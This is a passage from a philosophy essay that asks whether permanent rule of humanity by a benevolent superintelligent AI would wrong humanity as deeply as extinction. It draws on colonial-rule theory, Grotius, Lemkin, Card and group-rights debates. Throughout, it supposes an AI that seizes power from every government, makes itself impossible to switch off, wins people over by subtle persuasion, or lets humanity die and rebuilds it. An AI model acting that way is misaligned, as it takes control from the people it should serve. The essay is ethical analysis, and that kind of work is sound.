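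Pettit's account of domination supports a firmer objection. In *Republicanism* (1997), he quotes the eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley, who argued that if the British could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last penny. The size of the tax mattered less than the colonists' lack of control over it. Similarly, a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. The administrator dominates the islanders because only his goodwill prevents him from closing the hospital.

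But if the ruler is an AI system that its designers have made truly incapable of mistreating people, Priestley's worry about the last penny seems to lose its force. Pettit's followers can answer that the people it rules still don't control what it does, even if everything it does is harmless. That lack of control is a wrong, but less obviously a terrible one. Domination also comes in degrees, and a theory can explain why a kind master wrongs a slave without showing that the wrong is as bad as murder.

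In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism was wrong because it created political associations that denied their members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. She does not rely on the common view that colonisers did wrong by taking territory that belonged to someone else. By her standard, the administrator does wrong from the day he arrives, because he alone sets the terms.

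Ypi's account also suggests two remedies. The administrator could leave, or he could stay and share power with the islanders as equals. Sharing power would be difficult between humans and a vastly superior AI, but it isn't absurd, since adults differ greatly in intelligence and still have one vote each. A superintelligence that gave people a real veto over common decisions would come closer to equality than one that consulted them and then did as it pleased.

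Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), questions why unequal treatment of political groups should matter in itself. If only individuals ultimately matter, a group's claim to equal standing must come from its members' claims. It is easy to derive the islanders' claim this way, because they all had a voice in their assembly. It would be much harder if the administrator had deposed a local tyrant who had never consulted anyone. Humanity as a whole has never had an assembly, so such an account would have to start from the many governments and communities that the new ruler displaced.

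In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), Anna Stilz considers benevolent colonial rule and compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave: they governed unjustly, they denied their subjects democratic representation, or they imposed institutions that their subjects could not affirm as their own. Stilz defends the third. She argues that people have interests as "takers", who need security, justice and services, but also as "makers", who want to take part in political projects they believe in.

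The administrator satisfies the islanders as takers but gives them nothing to do as makers. Giving them votes in the distant state's elections might not help. They would be four thousand voters among perhaps fifty million, and even with democratic representation they might still see the laws as somebody else's.

This account is weak because people can come to affirm almost anything. The administrator's hospital is good, teachers praise him, and after a century the islanders may be proud to live under his rule. If they sincerely affirm it, the complaint against it seems to disappear. Stilz can reply that affirmation counts only if people form it freely, with access to criticism and alternatives. But a superintelligence skilled at persuasion might win people over so gently that nobody could tell whether they had been free to refuse.

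So Pettit, Ypi and Stilz all give reasons to condemn even the kindest ruler, at least while his subjects have no control, no equality or no wish to be ruled. Valentini's concern does not weaken the objection in the island case, where the assembly spoke for its members. Excellent treatment removes most of the objection only on Margalit and Raz's view. Together, these theories give a good answer to anyone who thinks comfortable subjugation would do no wrong. They don't show that the wrong is as deep as that of extinction, and they were not designed to make that comparison. They explain why one people should not rule another when both continue to exist.

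### One wrong or many

The argument from repetition tries to close the gap by using the one respect in which permanent subjugation is clearly worse than any colonial empire, namely its length:

1. Every generation of a people has a claim to govern itself.
2. Permanent subjugation violates that claim in each generation.
3. Extinction wrongs a people only once, because it leaves no later generations to wrong.
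4. Wrongs to a people add up.
5. However grave extinction is, subjugation that lasts long enough therefore wrongs a people more.

Each generation ruled without its consent adds the same amount of wrong, so the total wrong of permanent subjugation eventually exceeds the fixed wrong of extinction. If extinction is a thousand times as grave as ruling a single generation, subjugation becomes the greater wrong after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years. A protected humanity might last much longer than that.

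The result changes if the wrong becomes smaller over time. If each generation minds the ruler a little less, so that the wrong to it is nine-tenths of the wrong to its parents, the total never exceeds ten times *w*, even if the regime lasts forever. It therefore never reaches *E* if *E* is a thousand times *w*. Stilz's view gives a reason to expect some decline of this kind, because later generations may come to affirm the regime. On Pettit's view, the wrong need not shrink, because being content with the ruler gives subjects no more control.

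It is also doubtful that wrongs add up this way. If the kidnapper with the cellar gives his captive one order every morning for forty years, he commits more than fourteen thousand wrongs, while a murderer commits one, but nobody decides which crime is deeper by counting orders. The number of wrongs does matter, since forty years of captivity is much worse than one year, but enough small wrongs may never equal a single very grave one. The fourth step is therefore controversial even if the others are true.

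The third step has a different problem. Extinction happens once, but how much it takes from a people depends on how long they would otherwise have lasted. If they had a thousand generations ahead of them, extinction takes away a thousand generations of self-rule and everything else those generations would have had. If the future is counted on both sides, *E* also grows with *n*, and the wrong of subjugation never becomes as large. This applies the argument from inclusion to each generation separately.

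To keep *E* fixed, defenders of the argument must hold, as some contractualists do, that generations who never exist have no claims. On this view, the ruler would reduce the total wrong of subjugation by ensuring that fewer generations were born, and he could limit it to a single generation by sterilising everyone. Sterilisation would gravely wrong the living, but the view implies that a long enough period of kind rule would be a greater wrong, which many people will find hard to believe.

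### What later generations can complain about

The argument from repetition also depends on the claim that a permanent regime wrongs people born long after it took power, although many of them would not have existed without it. The administrator changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Parents who conceive a month later have a different child, so within a few generations everyone on the island will be someone who would not have been born if he had stayed at home. An islander of the tenth generation therefore cannot say that the conquest made her worse off. As long as her life is worth living, it is unclear how the conquest wronged her.

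Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), applies to any act that affects who will be born, and few acts would affect that more than permanent rule over a whole species.

One reply is that people can have complaints about how others treat them even if they would not exist without the plan to treat them that way. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child would not have existed without the agreement, and its life might still be worth living. Yet it would be strange to say that nobody had wronged the child.

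The islander can also complain about the present instead of the past. She would not exist without the conquest, but if the administrator restored the assembly and left tomorrow, she would still exist and could attend it. He therefore wrongs her now by staying. This seems to me the better reply for ordinary colonial rule, and it works for any ruler who could give up power.

The reply fails if nobody could give up power. Suppose the conquerors had installed an AI system that no one, including the system itself, could ever switch off or alter, and then died. Nobody would be refusing to free the tenth-generation islander, because nobody could free her. Only the conquerors did wrong, and she would never have been born without their act.

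Defenders of the argument can reply that her complaint belongs to the island people as a whole, which existed before the conquest and still exists ten generations later. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, compared a people to a river that stays the same while its water changes. The conquest did not create this people, so the people can say it would have been better off had the conquest never happened. Each new generation inherits the complaint by joining the people, much as new members of a club can object to an old theft from its funds.

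This answers the non-identity problem, provided a people can have claims at all, but it weakens the argument from repetition. If the victim is one continuing people, it also has a complaint about extinction, which takes away all its later centuries, including every century of self-rule. The unborn's lack of claims is then no longer a reason to keep *E* fixed, because the people that loses those centuries already exists when the killing begins.

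The argument therefore works best if we treat the victims as many and separate when counting the wrongs of subjugation, but as a single lasting victim when explaining how anyone in the distant future could have a complaint. Doing both at once requires the further claim that ruling a people wrongs it in some way beyond depriving it of self-rule, and does so anew for as long as the people lives. Pettit and Ypi offer some support for this claim, since both locate the wrong in a relationship between ruler and ruled, which extinction ends. Those who accept it can reasonably hold that endless subjugation is at least as deep a wrong as extinction. For those who see subjugation only as the loss of self-rule, its duration doesn't affect the ranking, because extinction also ends self-rule.

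## The view that a people under permanent rule has already ceased to exist

Grotius's comparison of a people to a river helped explain how the island people could still have a complaint ten generations after the conquest. But Grotius himself would probably have said that the island people no longer existed. The comparison comes from *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease* (book 2, chapter 9 of *The Law of War and Peace*, 1625), where he says that one way a people can come to an end is by losing its self-government to an outside power.

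If he is right, subjugation and extinction would both end humanity as a people. Extinction might still be far worse for individuals, but it would be hard to call it the deeper wrong to the group.

### Two ways for a people to end

Grotius approached the question as a lawyer. If a man dies without a will or relatives, his rights end, and if a royal family dies out, its power returns to the nation. A people, too, owns land and owes debts, so he needed to know when it stops existing.

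The deaths of its members don't show that a people has ceased to exist, because others are always replacing them. The Latin text of Grotius's *De iure belli ac pacis* (de Groot, 1939) includes a note on the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved for centuries by replacing its rotten timbers. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship, and Grotius sided with the Roman jurists, who thought it was. Newcomers don't end a people either. When the Roman governor Piso sneered that the Athenians of his day were only a mixture of other nations, Grotius attributed the remark to prejudice.

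On this account, the "spirit" that holds a people's members together is what lasts. Grotius defines this spirit as a full and perfect association in civil life, and says its first product is sovereign power. A people can therefore die in body or lose its "form and spirit".

A people dies in body if the sea or an earthquake destroys it. If the survivors are too few to make up a people, they keep the common property as private persons and lose whatever only a people can hold. The Latin text adds that plague, civil strife or force may scatter the citizens so widely that they cannot come together again.

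A people loses its form when its members lose the rights they held in common. This happens if a conqueror enslaves them all, as Alexander the Great did when he sold the Thebans. It also happens if they keep their personal liberty but no longer govern themselves, as in Grotius's main example, the Italian city of Capua.

After Capua deserted Rome for Hannibal, the Romans recaptured it in 211 BC. According to the Roman historian Livy, whom Grotius cites, they let people go on living there, but without a senate, a public council or magistrates. The inhabitants were to be a mere multitude under a prefect sent from Rome. Cicero said that not even the image of a republic remained. Grotius thought the same was true of any nation reduced to a province, and of cities that an emperor had put under a neighbouring city.

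Capua lost more than its government. Livy also reports that the Romans executed about seventy leading senators and sold many of the citizens into slavery. Those who stayed were largely resident foreigners, freed slaves, traders and craftsmen. The island is a purer example because the administrator took away only the assembly. On Grotius's account, the islanders would still have ceased to exist as a people on the day the administrator dissolved it.

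### Foreign rulers and native ones

For Grotius, a people can survive some losses of political freedom. A nation that goes into exile remains the same nation if it keeps its form. So does one that falls under an absolute king, provided he governs it "as head of that people, and not of any other". The islanders would still be a people under a local tyrant who abolished their assembly, even if they found him much worse than the administrator. Brett (2016), in *The space of politics and the space of war*, likewise explains that Grotius equates a people with a political community only while it has not surrendered to alien rule.

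It is unclear how this applies to an AI ruler. The administrator serves a distant state with its own people, but a superintelligence might not belong to any other people. If AI systems ran a civilisation across the galaxy and treated Earth as a minor district, humanity would resemble Capua. If a single system ruled only human beings, that system might be more like an absolute king.

Grotius's theory does not require a sovereign to belong to the people it governs. Brett, in *The subject of sovereignty*, reads him as allowing anyone or anything capable of exercising sovereignty to do so, from inside or outside the community, if somebody has legitimately given it that power. An AI that seized control would not meet this condition, at least by modern standards, although conquest could give a lawful title in Grotius's time. An AI that governments had freely put in charge might meet it, and humanity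 could then continue as a people even if it could not later take the power back.

Grotius also allows two peoples to unite without either losing its rights. The Sabines and Romans became a single commonwealth in this way. If humans and AI systems governed together on similar terms, humanity would not have ended.

### Destroying a way of life

Government is so important to Grotius that he does not ask whether the Capuans kept their language, gods or festivals. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Raphael Lemkin (1944), a Polish lawyer who had fled to the United States, took a much broader view of what a people can lose. He coined the word "genocide" for the destruction of a nation or ethnic group, which need not involve killing everyone at once. He had in mind a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life in order to annihilate the group.

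Lemkin divided genocide into two phases. The oppressor first destroys the oppressed group's "national pattern", meaning its institutions and way of life, and then imposes its own. It may impose this pattern on the population that remains, or it may remove the population and settle its own people on the land.

His examples came from the German occupation of Europe, and he sorted them into eight fields: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. In Luxembourg, the occupiers made German the only language of instruction and forced people with foreign first names to adopt German ones. In western Poland, they abolished local self-government, kept young Poles out of the liberal arts, and forbade Poles to marry each other without the governor's permission, which he normally refused. In Warsaw, they cut food rations to 66 per cent of the pre-war level for Poles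 and 20 per cent for Jews. The occupiers also murdered Jews, Poles and Russians in huge numbers.

Lemkin writes that genocide is directed against the group "as an entity" and attacks individuals as members of it. An occupier that confiscates houses because the owners have left the country may wrong only the owners, but one that confiscates them because the owners are Poles, Jews or Czechs also weakens those nations. Lemkin compares the destruction of a nation to murder on a vastly greater scale.

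Grotius holds that losing self-government is enough to end a people, but Lemkin counts the destruction of self-government as only one technique of genocide. The island's administrator uses none of the other techniques, and he has no plan to destroy the islanders as a group. So Lemkin could have condemned him for oppression, but hardly for genocide. The states that drafted the 1948 Genocide Convention adopted an even narrower definition, which left out cultural genocide.

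Lemkin's second phase could also happen without any plan. Suppose an AI ruler bans nothing, but machines write most of the songs, teach the children and settle family quarrels. Within a few generations, people might live almost entirely by customs the machines introduced. Because Lemkin defines genocide by its aim, this would not be genocide, but a way of life would still have disappeared.

### Social death

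The American philosopher Claudia Card (2003), in *Genocide and Social Death*, asked what genocide does to its victims that other mass murders do not. Her answer begins with *social vitality*, which depends on people's relationships with family, friends and neighbours, and with earlier and later generations. A shared language, traditions and unfinished projects connect the generations. These relationships give people an identity, which gives meaning to what they choose and achieve.

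*Social death* is the loss of this vitality. A person who suffers it may be physically healthy but have no community in which to live the life she knew. Card argues that social death is central to the evil of genocide, even when the perpetrators kill on a massive scale. She suggests that genocidal murder can be seen as an extreme means to social death. Lemkin had made a similar point in an article reproduced in Gariwo's *Genocide a modern crime*. He wrote that oppressors can try to destroy a nation by breaking up its institutions, culture, language and religion, and that if this fails they can use the machine gun as a last resort.

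On Card's account, social death can start long before any killing. The Nazis made German Jews stateless and barred them from earning a living, attending public schools, and using public transport. Card counts these measures as part of the genocide rather than preparation for it. Social death can also occur without killing, for example if a government takes children away to bring them up in another culture. When killing follows, social death makes it worse, because the victims die without the rituals and company that might have made dying bearable.

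Card took the term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, whose *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) describes slaves as people with no recognised social existence apart from their masters. Patterson called the children of slaves *natally alienated*, meaning cut off at birth from their ancestors and relatives. They could not count on staying with their parents, because an owner could sell parent or child at any time, and they could not inherit their ancestors' traditions or pass them on.

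Card questions the common assumption that social death must be less harmful than physical death. She argues only that its harm is "not necessarily less extreme", and she leaves open which is worse.

She also locates the harm in individuals. In the 2003 article, she treats the claim that genocide targets groups as convenient shorthand. In her view, genocide is distinctive because of a harm that each victim suffers for belonging to the group. This does not directly support the idea of a collective wrong. In the chapter *Genocide is social death* (2010), she writes of producing social death "in a people or community", and the book containing it treats groups as living things that can themselves do well or badly. That is closer to Lemkin's view.

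Neither version makes subjugation equal to extinction. Card calls mass murder the most extreme method of genocide because it denies its victims any social vitality. Extinction would end all human families, languages and traditions, so it would bring complete social death as well as physical death. Her account gives good reason to fear a ruler who breaks up families and forbids traditions, but it also fits the argument from inclusion.

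### Whether the survival of a culture is enough

A culture can survive even if many of its people have lost it. The philosopher Laurence Mordekhai Thomas, in *Vessels of Evil* (1993), argues that American slavery natally alienated its victims but the Holocaust did not. He considers members of an ethnic group natally alienated if the practices they are born into forcibly prevent most of them from taking a full part in their traditions and knowing them securely. After seven generations of slavery, he argues, enslaved people had lost all memory of their ancestors' cultures. The central traditions of Judaism survived, although Hitler intended to destroy them.

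The Nazis wiped out whole Jewish communities in eastern Europe and murdered millions of Yiddish speakers. Thomas replies that the Nazis killed these people as Jews, not as members of particular communities, and that the Jews as a whole survived.

Card answers that the survival of a tradition doesn't show that the victims could still live by it. A woman might come out of the camps knowing every prayer but having nobody left to say them with. Jews in the United States had kept the same traditions, but many survivors never managed to reconnect with them. Some of the children whom Christian families had hidden learned of their Jewish origins only late in life, and others never did. Card also argues that social death can be central to the Holocaust even though Jewish culture outlasted it, just as a mass murder can be genocide even if some of the intended victims live. She accepts that Thomas may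 be right about later generations, and that the descendants of African slaves may generally be further from their ancestral cultures than Holocaust survivors are from Judaism.

Thomas and Card are mostly answering different questions. Thomas asks whether a group's traditions lasted, while Card asks whether particular members kept a living connection to them. Thomas's question is more relevant to whether a group has ended, but Card's is more useful for understanding why its members might feel that their world had ended even if the group survived.

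The difference matters for the suggestion that an AI might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and cultural records. The new people could learn Yiddish, read the *Iliad* and revive any old religion. They might not be natally alienated on Thomas's definition, since they could know the old traditions and practise them freely. But no parent or teacher would have handed those traditions down to them, and no one alive would remember the earlier people. By Card's standard, they would know about a heritage but lack the relationships that once sustained it.

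Card worked mainly from history and the literature of the Holocaust. Wise (2017), in *Social death and the loss of a 'world'*, explored Card's idea through in-depth interviews with people who had moved to the United States or Britain from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains, two regions of Sudan affected by genocide. Wise concludes that the concept of social death is valuable for understanding the depth and character of what they suffered, which legal definitions often miss. Wise also thinks the usual contrast between harm to individuals and harm to groups is misleading, because relationships with others are part of being human.

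The interviews support Card's claim that losing a social world is a serious harm in its own right. They can't show how this harm compares with death, since only survivors can give interviews. The interviewees had also gone into exile, which separates people from their communities even without genocide, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from exile and how much from genocide. Conditions in Darfur and the Nuba Mountains were also very different from comfortable custody.

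### Gentle custody

If an AI ruler took over every government but left private life alone, people would still marry, argue about football, pray in their own languages and tell their grandchildren about their grandparents. If the ruler counts as an outside power, Grotius would have to say that every people on Earth had ceased to exist, as Capua did. Card would consider these groups still alive, because the relationships that make up their social vitality would be intact.

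Card might not call this kind of rule an evil. She reserves the word for wrongs that make people's lives unbearable, indecent or impossible, or that make their deaths indecent. Other injustices are relatively tolerable, such as unfair pay differences between people who all earn high salaries. Losing all control over humanity's future is much more serious, but people with otherwise full lives might still find it bearable.

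Grotius and Card would each reverse their verdict if the ruler were a home-grown dictator. Suppose an islander seizes power, bans the old religion and language, and takes children from their parents so that the children forget that religion and language. Grotius would say the people survives because the dictator governs as its own head, while Card would say it is suffering social death.

Grotius's view that a people under gentle custody has ceased to exist is convincing if a people is a legal person that owns land, owes debts and makes decisions. A court can dissolve a company while all its former employees are alive and well, and nobody regards this as killing. But the islanders are more than a company, because they still have a shared language, a history and graves to visit. They would be baffled to hear that their people had died when the assembly closed.

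The view also has an implausible consequence if the ruler later becomes violent. Suppose the administrator governs the island for a century and then poisons the wells. If the island people ceased to exist when he arrived, the poisoning wrongs four thousand individuals but not a people. Yet in 1944, when the Poles had no government on their own soil, Lemkin had no doubt that a Polish nation existed and that the Germans were trying to destroy it.

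The view also doesn't support the claim that subjugation becomes a deeper wrong the longer it lasts. If a people ceases to exist on the first day of foreign rule, it isn't there to be wronged again in each later generation, so subjugation would wrong it only once, as extinction does.

### Whether a people can come back

An obvious objection is that a people can regain its government, whereas the dead cannot come back to life. Grotius himself gives this some support. A note in the Latin text cites the Roman historian Velleius, who wrote that Capua recovered its rights about 152 years after the Romans made it a prefecture. If Velleius is right, Capua's loss of its rights was not much like a death, because it was reversed.

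Grotius discusses recovery at more length in *Of the Right of Postliminium*, a chapter in the third book of the same work. Under postliminium, a rule of Roman law, a free citizen whom an enemy had captured and enslaved regained all his former rights when he returned home. Grotius applies the rule to nations too, so a free people that an enemy has subjugated recovers its former condition when its allies liberate it. The comparison suggests that a conquered people still exists, as a prisoner of war does.

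But the comparison fails if the whole population has scattered and "every peculiar characteristic" of the nation has gone, because the people who later rebuild it are a new people. Grotius says this of Thebes and of Saguntum, a Spanish city that its former inhabitants got back after only eight years. The Thessalians had owed the Thebans money before Alexander sold the Thebans into slavery, and the later Thebans could not claim the debt, partly because they were not the same people. Grotius likens this to a Roman marriage, which resumed after a captive spouse came home only if the couple consented to it again.

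Capua's own recovery is doubtful by this standard. The city regained its rights in 59 BC, when Julius Caesar had a law passed to settle about twenty thousand Roman citizens there. Capua had a government again, but many of the people it governed had no connection with the city that had joined Hannibal.

The objection therefore weakens with time. After ten thousand years of AI custody, people might be able to govern themselves again but not to revive any nation that existed before the takeover. Destruction during the occupation can have the same effect. Lemkin warned that liberation could bring compensation but could never restore human lives, treasures of art or historical archives. A conqueror can destroy the art and archives without killing anyone.

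People who can't revive an old nation can still found a new one, as the later Thebans did, but extinction rules out both. Subjugation would do the same only if the ruler made its subjects incapable of self-government, perhaps by altering them over many generations until they no longer wanted to decide anything for themselves. Their descendants would be alive, but freeing them would not restore a self-governing people.

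A better reply for defenders of Grotius's view is that the subjugation in question is permanent. When a patient's heart stops, doctors may be able to restart it, so they declare her dead only once the loss is irreversible. If self-government is a people's vital function, then a people that has lost it for good is dead in much the same sense. Capua's recovery would show only that it had not really died.

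This reply has the awkward result that whether a people is dead depends on what happens later. In 100 BC, nobody in Capua could have known whether the city was dead or would be restored, as it later was under Caesar. Likewise, the subjects of an AI ruler could not be sure that their people had ceased to exist until they were sure the ruler would never lose or give up its power.

The reply also assumes that a people cannot survive without self-government. A patient who will never walk again is still alive because her heart and brain work. Similarly, a people that has permanently lost its government may live on through its families, languages and customs. Whether permanent rule ends a people therefore depends on which of these functions is essential to its existence, not only on whether the loss is permanent.

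The reason the subjugation is permanent also matters. If the AI ruler could hand back power but never will, its subjects are like prisoners whose jailer could release them but never will, and such prisoners are still alive. The comparison with death is closer if nobody, including the ruler, could ever restore self-government.

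## Whether humanity is a collective that can be wronged

The arguments about wrongs to a people apply to the whole species only if humanity is also a group that can be wronged, and many philosophers and lawyers think it is not. If an administrator closes an island people's assembly, it is easy to say what was lost and who lost it. This is harder to say for humanity, which has never had an assembly.

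### The sceptics' case

The most thorough sceptics deny that any group has moral rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, a survey by the political philosopher Peter Jones, quotes Jan Narveson's view that only individuals can make decisions, hold values or reason. Courts find it useful to treat a company as a person, but nobody can morally wrong a legal fiction. If Narveson is right, extinction and subjugation each wrong some eight billion people, and humanity is not an additional victim.

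Other sceptics accept that some groups have rights but deny that humanity is one of them. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes aggregates, such as the people at a bus stop, from organisations, such as the Red Cross. Organisations have official roles, rules and ways of making decisions, and they remain the same when their members change. Humanity has no official roles or rules, no one who can speak for it, and no process for admitting members.

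In *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2004) argues that humanity is not a political community because it lacks the shared customs, languages and projects that hold such a community together despite its members' differences. He concludes that, in the sense that matters for making laws, "there is no such people as 'humanity.'"

If so, a conqueror of the world would not deprive humanity of self-government, because humanity never had it. An AI that seized power everywhere would displace about two hundred national governments, but none of them governed humanity as a whole.

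Self-determination also seems to require other groups. Jones notes that a nation's right to it is most obviously a right against other nations, and humanity has no other nation to hold it against. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, in *The Concept of the Political*, held that an enemy exists only where one fighting group of people confronts another. He inferred that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet" (quoted in Kumankov 2015).

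Schmitt's qualification matters here because a superintelligent AI could be such an outside power. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, also denies that a group needs an outsider to have an identity. Even if a person becomes a self only through recognition by other people, it does not follow that the same is true of groups. A right also does not depend on anyone having been there to violate it. A woman who has lived alone on a remote island since childhood has a right not to be enslaved by the first sailors who land there.

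The objection that humanity has no common government is harder to answer, but it counts mainly against subjugation as a collective wrong. Humanity can stop existing even though it never had a government to lose. Sceptics who allow groups some rights therefore have more reason to doubt that subjugation wrongs humanity than to doubt that extinction does.

### What has to survive

"Humanity" could simply mean all living human beings. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests this definition with cases in which some people survive but humanity seems to be over:

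- A catastrophe leaves so few people that they can feed themselves but never rebuild the population.
- A virus, or extreme dependence on technology, destroys people's intelligence, and with it complex language, art and science.
- Everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends in all three cases. On this view, it also ends if machines replace people, even if the machines have everything else that makes human lives good. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would count some such successors as part of humanity.

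On this definition, a brutal permanent tyranny ends humanity just as a massacre does. Living comfortably in the custody of AI would end it too if people relied on machines so heavily that they could no longer think for themselves. But humanity would survive under a ruler who left people intelligent, cultured and flourishing.

Making flourishing part of the definition of humanity seems a mistake. A man in a labour camp is still the same man, and freeing him doesn't make him someone new. Likewise, if a worldwide tyranny collapsed after a century of misery, we would say that humanity had survived it. The permanent loss of reason, however, is more like a death.

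Finneron-Burns also discusses Johann Frick's view that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) write in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Frick thinks extinction is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole, not because of its effect on any individual. But a collective wrong requires someone to hold the right that is violated, and something can have value without having claims. The Great Sphinx is valuable, and blowing it up would be wrong, but doing so would not wrong the Sphinx.

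### Who holds a group's rights

There are two main accounts of who might hold a group right. On the *corporate* account, the group itself holds the right, much as a person would. On the *joint* account, which Jones calls "collective", the members hold it together, although none of them holds it alone.

Joseph Raz gives the best-known version of the joint account. For Raz, someone has a right when their interests are a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. A group has a joint right if it meets three conditions:

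1. The interests of human beings justify the duty.
2. Those interests are the members' interests in a public good, and the right is a right to that good.
3. No single member's interest is enough to justify the duty.

Jones gives the example of a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety may not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the combined safety of all pedestrians may. The pedestrians then have a joint right to the walkways, even though they have no constitution, leader or common culture. Jones therefore thinks a shared interest can be enough to make people a group with a right.

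This answers much of the sceptics' case, because humanity could hold joint rights in the same way. Everyone has an interest in a world where no single power rules without limits. One person's interest might not oblige a powerful state to abandon a useful AI project, but everyone's interest together plausibly could. One person's wish for future generations does not oblige anybody else to have children, but billions of people's shared interest in the species continuing is a strong reason not to sterilise everyone. On the joint account, extinction and subjugation can both wrong humanity even if humanity is nothing more than its members.

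The joint account also supports the argument from repetition. The legal philosopher Dwight Newman points out that if the members hold the right, its holder changes whenever the membership does. Under permanent subjugation, each generation would therefore have its own right to self-government, and the ruler would violate each of these rights in turn.

If unborn generations have no claims, the lost future counts as part of the wrong of extinction only to the extent that living people have an interest in that future. Some people devote their lives to projects that will take centuries, while others care little about what happens after their grandchildren die. On the joint account, extinction can therefore be a collective wrong, but how deep a wrong it is depends heavily on how much the future matters to those alive now.

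On the corporate account, humanity is a single victim that lasts through the generations, so extinction deprives it of its whole future. That usually makes extinction the deeper wrong, but not always. Jones describes a football club that aims to be as successful as possible against its rivals. Suppose a rival buys the club and orders it to lose every match for ever. The club still exists, but some supporters might reasonably wish that the rival had closed it instead.

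Whether survival is good for a group may depend on the group's purpose, and humanity has never agreed on one. If humanity's purpose is to govern itself, permanent subjugation and extinction both defeat it. If its purpose is to pass on life and culture, it may still be able to do most of that under a mild ruler.

Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, defends the corporate account and complains that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism almost as a religious principle. Seymour prefers the approach of John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which is about relations between politically organised peoples. Someone could accept that each of these peoples has rights and still deny that humanity is itself a people.

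The two accounts also differ over harm from within the group. On the joint account, a group can hold rights only against outsiders, as Adina Preda explains in *Group rights and shared interests*. If everyone freely chose to stop having children, or to hand all power to machines, that choice would not violate humanity's joint rights. On the corporate account, humanity could have a complaint against its present members. A human dictator is less of a problem for the joint account, because everyone else can form a group that holds a right against him.

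### Whether the victim must be an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group must have something like goals and beliefs about the world, and act on them with at least minimal consistency. A company can meet these conditions because its procedures turn its members' opinions into company decisions, which may differ from what any particular member wants. States, churches and voluntary associations can too.

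Humanity only occasionally comes close to acting as a single agent. Governments cooperated to eradicate smallpox and to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But humanity has no general procedure for adopting a goal, resolving contradictions between its goals, or stopping one part from undoing what another part does. The United Nations does not provide one. Luban notes that its political authority depends almost entirely on the acquiescence of states, which put their own citizens first.

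The choice theory of rights gives rights only to beings who can choose how to exercise them. Preda infers that only groups with procedures for making decisions can have rights, so on this view humanity has none if it lacks such procedures. The interest theory requires only interests. As Keith Graham argues, a group can be a moral *patient*, meaning that others can treat it justly or unjustly, without being an agent. A newborn baby cannot make agreements or claim anything, yet others can wrong it deeply.

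The interest theory is more convincing on this point, since the choice theory would also deny rights to the baby. But the interest theory doesn't imply that every large population is a moral patient in its own right. Newman and others still have to show that humanity has interests distinct from those of its members. The joint account avoids this difficulty by relying on interests the members share.

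If humanity is a moral patient but not an agent, it has no power to act as a whole that subjugation could take away. Subjugation could still prevent humanity from ever acquiring that power. Someone who keeps a child dependent for life wrongs her even though she has never been independent. Extinction would equally prevent humanity from acquiring that power.

Conquest can also help create a people. The Indonesian archipelago contained many kingdoms and hundreds of ethnic groups before the Dutch brought it under one administration. By the 1920s, nationalists were demanding independence for all of its inhabitants as a single people. A worldwide ruler might similarly give humanity the common institutions and grievance it now lacks. Sceptics might then have to accept that subjugation wrongs humanity, although perhaps only after these had developed.

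### Crimes against humanity

The Allied powers included "crimes against humanity" in the 1945 charter for the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Luban points out that "humanity" can mean either *humankind*, all human beings taken together, or *humanness*, the quality of being human. The phrase seems to treat humanity as a victim only in the first sense. A sadistic murder may violate its victim's humanness without affecting everyone else's interests. Luban thinks crimes against humanity violate humanness and also affect everyone's interests, but he attributes humankind's interest in suppressing them to individual people, not to a collective.

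Hannah Arendt gave one explanation of the violation in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book about the trial of a Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She called genocide "an attack upon human diversity as such" and thought words like "humanity" would have no meaning without this diversity. If diversity is what matters, extinction is the greatest possible offence, because it ends every difference between people. Subjugation might come close if the rulers made everyone alike, but it would be a much smaller offence if they protected every language and religion.

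But diversity cannot be all that matters. If a conqueror killed nearly everyone but preserved one flourishing village from each of the world's peoples, most of the diversity between groups would survive. Luban agrees with the political theorist Richard Vernon that exterminating a human group would be a crime against humanity even if all groups were alike. Luban also argues that Arendt confuses differences between groups with differences between individuals.

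Luban's own theory starts from the claim that human beings are political animals. Tigers mostly live alone, and ants soon die outside the colony, but humans are in between. We need to live in groups, but those groups can threaten our interests and even our lives, so we have to keep negotiating the terms on which we belong to them. Crimes against humanity turn that political life against the people it should protect, for example when a government murders or enslaves part of its own population.

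This picture of human nature best supports ranking subjugation as the greater offence. An all-powerful ruler would end the negotiation over how society as a whole should work and leave people living a little like ants. The commentary *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani* sums up Luban's premise as the claim that we can live human lives only in political communities. If that is literally true, life under such a ruler might not count as a human life. But people under a mild ruler could still argue about how to run their villages, clubs and families, so they would keep some political life.

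Luban's definition of a crime against humanity, however, covers only the most severe violence and persecution. He observes that the Roman, Han, Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires generally aimed to rule other peoples, not exterminate them, and would probably have been baffled by the idea of destroying a source of wealth and power. A kind AI ruler would resemble a very mild empire, so it would not commit a crime against humanity in Luban's sense, while a ruler that exterminated its subjects would commit an extreme form of the crime.

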